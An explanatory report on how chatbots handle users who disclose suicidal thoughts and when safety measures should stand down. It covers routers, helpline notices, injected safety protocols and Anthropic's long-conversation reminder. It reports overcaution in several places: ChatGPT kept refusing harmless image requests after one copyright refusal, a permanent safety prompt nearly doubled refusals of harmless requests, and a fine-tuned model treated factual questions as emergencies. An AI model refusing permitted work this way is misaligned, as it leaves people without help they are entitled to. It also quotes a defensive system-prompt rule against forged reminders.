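OpenAI's notes on new models list no further change to the safety router up to August 2026, and its *ChatGPT release notes* for late September and October don't mention one either. The release notes describe GPT-6 Sol as the chat model for most paying users and GPT-6 Luna as the one for free users. The arrangement of autumn 2025 has therefore ended in its original form. OpenAI has announced neither the router's removal nor a replacement, so it is not publicly known whether a successor still runs for paying users in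 December 2026.

A router is less necessary than it was. It made sense when OpenAI's default model handled distress worse than another model the company already had. Once OpenAI improved the default model, switching offered little extra safety and still annoyed people. Routing could become useful again if a company offered a specialised crisis model or let users keep older models with weaker training.

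The audit by Nepal and colleagues can't settle the question because it didn't test the ChatGPT app. A researcher would have to run the same script in the app on both free and paid accounts, and record the text of each reply and any change of model.

### Whether anyone calls

None of the companies has published how many people use a helpline after seeing its notice. The published figures and claims measure something else:

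| Source | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's help pages | Research finding that talking to a crisis counsellor reduces distress | How many users contact one because of a notice |
| Bell and Richardson | The design of Gemini's panel, and $30 million over three years for helplines | Whether a lasting option leads to more calls |
| *Beyond Simulations* | Whether Ash users received crisis resources | Whether they used them |

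The claims about counselling may well be correct, but they concern people who contact a helpline, and a notice does no good if everyone dismisses it. *Beyond Simulations* acknowledges that outcome studies still need to establish how safety interventions affect people's willingness to seek help.

The evidence on routing has the same gap. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares GPT-5 Instant before and after its October update, but only on the quality of its replies. OpenAI hasn't reported whether people whose messages went to the safer model felt better, sought help or stopped confiding in ChatGPT.

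The companies could count how often people tap a notice, but a low rate wouldn't necessarily mean the notice had failed. In the earlier illustrative example, only about one in forty of the detector's flags was correct. If half of the people at risk tapped the notice and nobody else did, the overall rate would be just over 1%. The count would also miss users who saw the number and called from another phone.

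A company could test return rules more fairly by randomly assigning some users to a notice that doesn't return for two hours and others to one that stays on the screen, then comparing how many open the helpline page or start a safety plan. Everyone would still get the first notice, so the trial wouldn't withhold the basic referral from anyone. It would be harder to learn whether anyone was safer afterward, because Koko's safety plan is anonymous and neither Koko nor the helplines receive anything from the user's conversations with Claude. That protects people who might otherwise be afraid to seek help, but researchers would need users to agree to a follow-up.

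## Adding safety instructions to the model's context

Context injection adds instructions for the model to read before it replies. Unlike an on-screen notice, this can change the reply, and unlike a router, it keeps the same model answering. Developers can rewrite the instructions without retraining the model and remove them when the danger has passed, so the method looks well suited to step-down. In the best-documented example, Areias, Botelho and colleagues at the company Sword Health tested it in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*.

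### From a flag to a protocol

The system handles each message in up to three steps. A small classifier with 4 billion parameters labels the message safe, self-harm or harm to others, taking into account the conversation so far. The researchers tuned it to miss as few dangerous messages as possible, which causes more false alarms. Flagged messages go to a "pass-gate", where GPT-5-chat reasons about whether the danger is real and current. It should reject flags raised by figures of speech, academic discussion and accounts of the past that show no present risk. If it confirms the danger, the system adds a written protocol to the answering model's context before the model replies.

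On one public set of single prompts, the pass-gate cut the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged from 10.0% to 1.6%, while the share of risky prompts caught fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%.

The self-harm protocol tells the answering model to acknowledge the disclosure with empathy, state its concern openly and avoid minimising what the user has said. If danger is imminent, the model should encourage the user to contact a crisis service. It should also stay calm and keep a supportive conversation going afterwards.

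In the invented conversation, the wish not to wake up would qualify because the protocol covers passive suicidal thoughts. However, the pass-gate's policy calls for the agent to clarify an indirect statement before escalating. The remark about the books is also indirect, so under the same policy the agent should ask about it.

The system also needs some memory between those two remarks. Without it, the system would drop the protocol at the first question about castles and restart it at the next worrying remark, perhaps with the same phone number. Areias and colleagues therefore use "short-term conversational state tracking", which keeps the guidance active across turns while risk continues, without restarting the protocol each time. They describe it in only one sentence, so it is unclear how many turns the guidance lasts without another worrying remark, or what ends it.

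A simple version could record when the protocol began and whether the user already has the helpline number. On later turns, the system would add a shorter instruction, such as "The user has the helpline number and declined to call. Stay attentive, and repeat the number only if the danger grows."

The published prompts contain no rule for returning to normal conversation. The closest is the instruction to maintain supportive dialogue after escalation, which keeps the model in the conversation but doesn't specify when it can stop being extra cautious. The supplement gives the prompts only as lists of principles, so the prompts actually used may contain more.

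### What the psychologists found

The researchers built 200 simulated users from real posts about mental health, and each talked to GPT-5-chat and to the open model Qwen3.5-27B. Each conversation split into two branches when the system first confirmed a risk. The answering model received the protocol in one branch and continued without guidance in the other. The branches are identical up to the split, so differences earlier in the conversation can't affect the comparison.

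After the researchers removed duplicates, 662 transcripts remained. Five licensed psychologists, who didn't know that there were two conditions, labelled the risk in them and rated how the model handled it. At least three read each transcript. The figures below are percentages, estimated with a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between conversations.

| Rating | Qwen, no protocol | Qwen, protocol | GPT-5-chat, no protocol | GPT-5-chat, protocol |
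|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 28.3 | 87.5 | 62.9 | 88.5 |
| Under-escalation | 63.9 | 4.3 | 31.5 | 6.2 |
| Over-escalation | 6.5 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| No meaningful response | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The models' results were far apart without the injected instructions and almost equal with them. Both models already had their developers' safety training, so the experiment measures what injection adds to that training and can't show whether injection works better. GPT-5-chat gained less, probably because its training already produced some of the desired behaviour. The version tested dates from 3 October 2025, the day of OpenAI's update for sensitive conversations. GPT-5-chat's gain is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points, and a newer model might gain less.

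Detection looks strong for whole conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85, but sensitivity falls to 0.57 for individual turns. Part of the drop comes from psychologists disagreeing about when risk begins. When at least two saw risk in a conversation, they picked the same starting turn 61% of the time. But the system was also often late. In 55 of 264 risky conversations, it first flagged danger two or more turns after the psychologists did, and in another 21 it never flagged any.

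The single-turn figure matters more for renewed risk, because a conversation counts as caught if the system flags the opening wish, even if it then misses the books. A missed turn does less harm if the guidance from the first flag is still active, but that depends on the state tracking, which the study didn't test separately.

The psychologists also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the model preserved its rapport with the user. With the protocol, the odds of a higher rating roughly doubled for Qwen and did not clearly change for GPT-5-chat. This is weak evidence that a protocol preserves the relationship. The raters' agreement on rapport was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 for escalation. The rapport rating also partly measures safety, since a model that missed the risk would get the lowest score however pleasant it was. Qwen may have scored higher largely because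 it handled the danger better.

The study also reports no separate result for how well the model returned to ordinary conversation. The rubric counts returning too soon as under-escalation, and the rapport score considers whether the model returned when clinically appropriate, so a good or bad return could have changed either score. Most conversations were too short to show much of a return. Half had 13 turns or fewer, and the simulated user ended the chat once it considered its story complete. The study doesn't report how the system did with the 18 simulated users who had a "deflector" personality or the 13 "minimizers", who might well have changed the subject.

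Areias and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may lack the ambiguity and inconsistency of people in a real crisis. No one rated the replies that followed a false alarm in a safe conversation, so the low over-escalation figures cover only people at risk. At a specificity of 0.85, about 20 of the 136 safe conversations set off the protocol. All of those false alarms were for harm to others, since the system never wrongly labelled a conversation as self-harm. The tidiness of the simulations probably helped it avoid that error, because its specificity was 0.94 on real Reddit posts. Nearly all the researchers work for Sword Health, which paid for the study.

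### A warning needs instructions with it

An injected message can tell the model that a user is at risk, tell it how to respond, or do both. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested the two parts separately and together. They gave eight models social media posts about suicide and self-harm from three collections. Each model answered with the post alone, with a label describing it, with a protocol developed with clinicians, and with both the label and the protocol. Another model checked each reply for 29 faults, including inattention, stigma and wrong information.

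The label alone did not reliably help. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, it made four of the eight models significantly worse and none significantly better. For example, the share of GPT-4o-mini's replies with at least one fault rose from 39% to 57%. Telling models what the post was about made them refuse less often, but some then made new mistakes. On posts from X, the share of Gemma-3-27B's replies containing wrong information rose from 14% to 63%. Errors across models included dubious support services and needless escalation.

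The protocol alone reduced the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the protocol with the label did so in all 24. On the Reddit posts, only about 2% to 3% of replies were faulty when both were used.

This is relevant to OpenAI's safety summaries because a note that the user recently said they wanted to die is more like the label than the protocol. ChatGPT's training may make up for what the note leaves out, but a similar note probably won't help much if a developer adds it to a model without that training.

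Experiments by Goel and colleagues also show that the protocol does more than stop the model from refusing. In Phi-4-mini, a small open model, they found a pattern of activity linked to refusing harmful requests. The same pattern contributed to refusing people who disclosed suicidal thoughts. On a sample rich in refusals, suppressing the pattern made the model refuse less, but faulty replies rose from 45% to 71%. When they gave the model the protocol and then partly restored the pattern, it refused more often, yet only 3.7% of its replies were faulty.

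Every test used a single post and a single reply, so the results don't show whether the benefit lasts over several later turns on an unrelated topic. The protocol has three levels, for crisis, elevated and standard concern, and the lowest asks for empathy without unnecessary crisis measures. A designer could have the agent move down these levels after a disclosure as a partial step-down, but nobody has tested this.

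### Prompting compared with training

If most of the benefit comes from the protocol, a developer could leave it in the system prompt permanently and drop the classifier. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) compared a similar approach with training. They gave one version of Qwen3.5-27B a long system prompt based on crisis counselling and related methods, and fine-tuned another on about 7,000 example requests and replies. The main test used 500 requests, a fifth of them about suicide or self-harm and the rest about violence, weapons, drugs or sexual crimes.

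| Version | Overall quality, 0–100 | Relevance, 1–5 | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, minimal prompt | 71.9 | 3.90 | 12.4% | 63.0% |
| Original, long safety prompt | 92.0 | 4.52 | 24.0% | 78.5% |
| Fine-tuned, minimal prompt | 82.7 | 3.37 | 4.8% | 15.0% |

The last two columns come from a separate public test that pairs harmless requests with dangerous ones that look much the same.

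The prompt produced the best replies but nearly doubled the refusals of harmless requests. A question about how people died in a medieval siege is harmless but looks dangerous, so a permanent safety prompt risks making the agent mildly protective with every user. The system from Sword Health would limit this problem to conversations it had flagged, which is a good argument for keeping the classifier.

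The fine-tuned model offered a referral in 99.8% of its replies, but it often used a crisis template that didn't fit and sometimes treated a factual question as an emergency. On the public test, it let most unsafe requests through. The researchers wrote only 14 sample replies and reused them across all the training examples, so the model had little chance to learn when a different reply was needed. Companies train on far more varied replies, so these results don't show that training is the worse method in general.

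Barmina and colleagues used a language model to score the replies, and its scores agreed only moderately well with those of two human raters. They also tested only single messages.

No published study seems to compare all three designs (training, a separate classifier and added instructions) on the same conversations. Products usually combine them, as the chatbot in *Beyond Simulations* does. Anthropic explains in *Protecting well-being of users* that it shapes Claude's behavior through both a system prompt and reinforcement learning, but its December 2025 tests left the prompt out, so they don't show how much the prompt adds.

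### The long-conversation reminder

Anthropic's experience in 2025 shows how users can react to injected instructions. In a New York Times investigation excerpted in Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour, said chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that they have wandered into absurd territory. Anthropic had introduced a new system to address the problem. It wanted Claude to treat users' theories critically and express concern at mood shifts or grandiose thoughts.

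The investigation doesn't name that system, but its aims match those of the "long-conversation reminder", a block of text that users began to notice around then. According to UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem*, the reminder told Claude to avoid flattery, evaluate claims critically and watch for signs of mania or psychosis. An unverified copy that a user posted as *Long Conversation Reminder Tags* also asks Claude to stay objective about conflicts between people, and to break character in a long roleplay if the user seems confused about what Claude is.

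Users complained that Claude's personality changed partway through a chat. UX Magazine describes a productive collaboration in which Claude became critical once the reminder appeared, and quotes a user whose long conversations all ended up about how annoying the reminders were. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't show how many people had this experience.

The complaints are still easy to understand, because the reminder depended on a chat's length rather than on any sign of danger. Someone who had spent the evening happily discussing castles could get the same colder replies as someone losing touch with reality. Length also gives no natural point for step-down, since a long chat never becomes short again, so the only obvious way to escape the reminder was to open a new chat.

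Anthropic seems to have narrowed the reminder more than replaced it. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a Spanish-language page with English prompts from November 2025 and January 2026, still lists the reminder. By then the guidance on mania and psychosis was in the system prompt, where it applies from the first message and calls for consistent care throughout the conversation. The prompt describes the reminder as a way to help Claude remember its instructions. Claude should follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise "continue normally".

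That last phrase is a small step-down rule, because it lets Claude keep talking about castles when the reminder doesn't fit. But the same prompt tells Claude that Anthropic will never send a reminder that loosens its restrictions, and to be wary of any text in the user's message that encourages it to act against its values. This protects against users who forge messages from Anthropic. It also means that a reminder can only add caution, so Claude has to work out for itself when to relax.

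The prompt also says that if Claude suspects a mental health crisis, it should "avoid asking safety assessment questions" and instead express concern and offer resources. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, which used no system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety every time the user first declined a referral. If the current app still includes the older instruction, Claude may ask fewer safety questions there and refer users more often, which could be another reason Common Sense Media found it so firm. Both prompts were for an earlier model, though. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, and only some chats use it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either instruction is still in use.

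Anthropic has since added a gentler kind of reminder, which is directed at the user and does not change Claude's instructions. Users have been able to set optional break reminders and quiet hours since July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

### When an old instruction stays in the chat

An instruction left in the chat remains part of the model's input for every later reply. Suppose the system adds "The user may be suicidal. Prioritise safety" after the opening wish and never removes it. Forty turns later, the instruction is still there when the model answers a question about monastery libraries. The model may give it little weight by then, or it may leave out a harmless story about a monk's death because of it.

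Caution lingered after a different kind of safety intervention in *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026). DeVilling asked ChatGPT to remove a watermark from a copyrighted photograph, and it refused. He then asked for unrelated pictures, such as a coffee cup on a wooden table. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 harmless requests across 30 chats, but none of 40 in ten chats without the photograph. The refusals showed no sign of fading over the roughly nine minutes of the longest chat, though requests for computer code still worked. In 13 of the chats, ChatGPT attributed the block to earlier messages.

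Nobody outside OpenAI knows the cause, which could be a hidden instruction, a separate filter or ChatGPT's own earlier refusals. The study also covers only one product on one day in November 2025, and it concerns copyright. But it shows that one refusal can be followed by unnecessary refusals for the rest of the chat. A suicidal user who has started asking about castles would have more reason than most to think those refusals were about them.

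Developers also have a financial reason to leave old instructions in place. They can save money by storing the processed beginning of a conversation and reusing it, but if they change anything early on, they have to pay to process everything after it again. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, therefore advises against editing or removing an instruction once they have sent it. By default, a new instruction applies from the point where they add it.

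The guide offers two ways around this, neither designed for crises:

- **An instruction for one turn.** Claude reads it before its next reply and stops receiving it once the user writes again. The feature has been in testing since August 2026.
- **A later instruction that overrides the earlier one.** The guide mentions an "exit notice" for when a developer turns a special mode off.

The one-turn instruction would fit the tracking rule described earlier. The system would add the safety guidance on every turn while caution stayed at 0.3 or above, then stop. With the invented scores, Claude would receive the guidance for the disclosure and the next four turns, but not for the fifth question about castles. The weakness is that all the guidance would disappear at once, including any instruction to ask about a remark like the one about the books.

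An exit notice can preserve that part. Anthropic advises developers to state what has changed instead of ordering Claude to ignore the user. A notice might read: "The user voiced a passive wish to die an hour ago, declined the helpline and has talked about history since. Answer normally, don't repeat the helpline number, and if a new sign of danger appears, ask about it gently." This is a partial step-down. It tells Claude both what happened and how to respond, and the findings of Goel and colleagues suggest Claude needs both.

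The notice could also restore the persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares two ways of keeping a simulated speaker in role, repeating the full persona description or giving a brief prompt to remember it. It tests each on a fixed schedule and an adaptive one. A brief prompt would probably be enough for a history tutor returning from a crisis response.

Even if the safety instruction is removed at the right time, its effect may not end at once, because the careful replies written under it stay in the chat and the model may continue in the same manner. The user may also have to help the agent resume. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether a model that has been too cautious becomes useful again once the user explains that they meant no harm. Here, the user might answer the question about the books with "I'm moving house on Friday", and the agent should accept this enough to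 go back to the monastery while still taking into account how the evening began.
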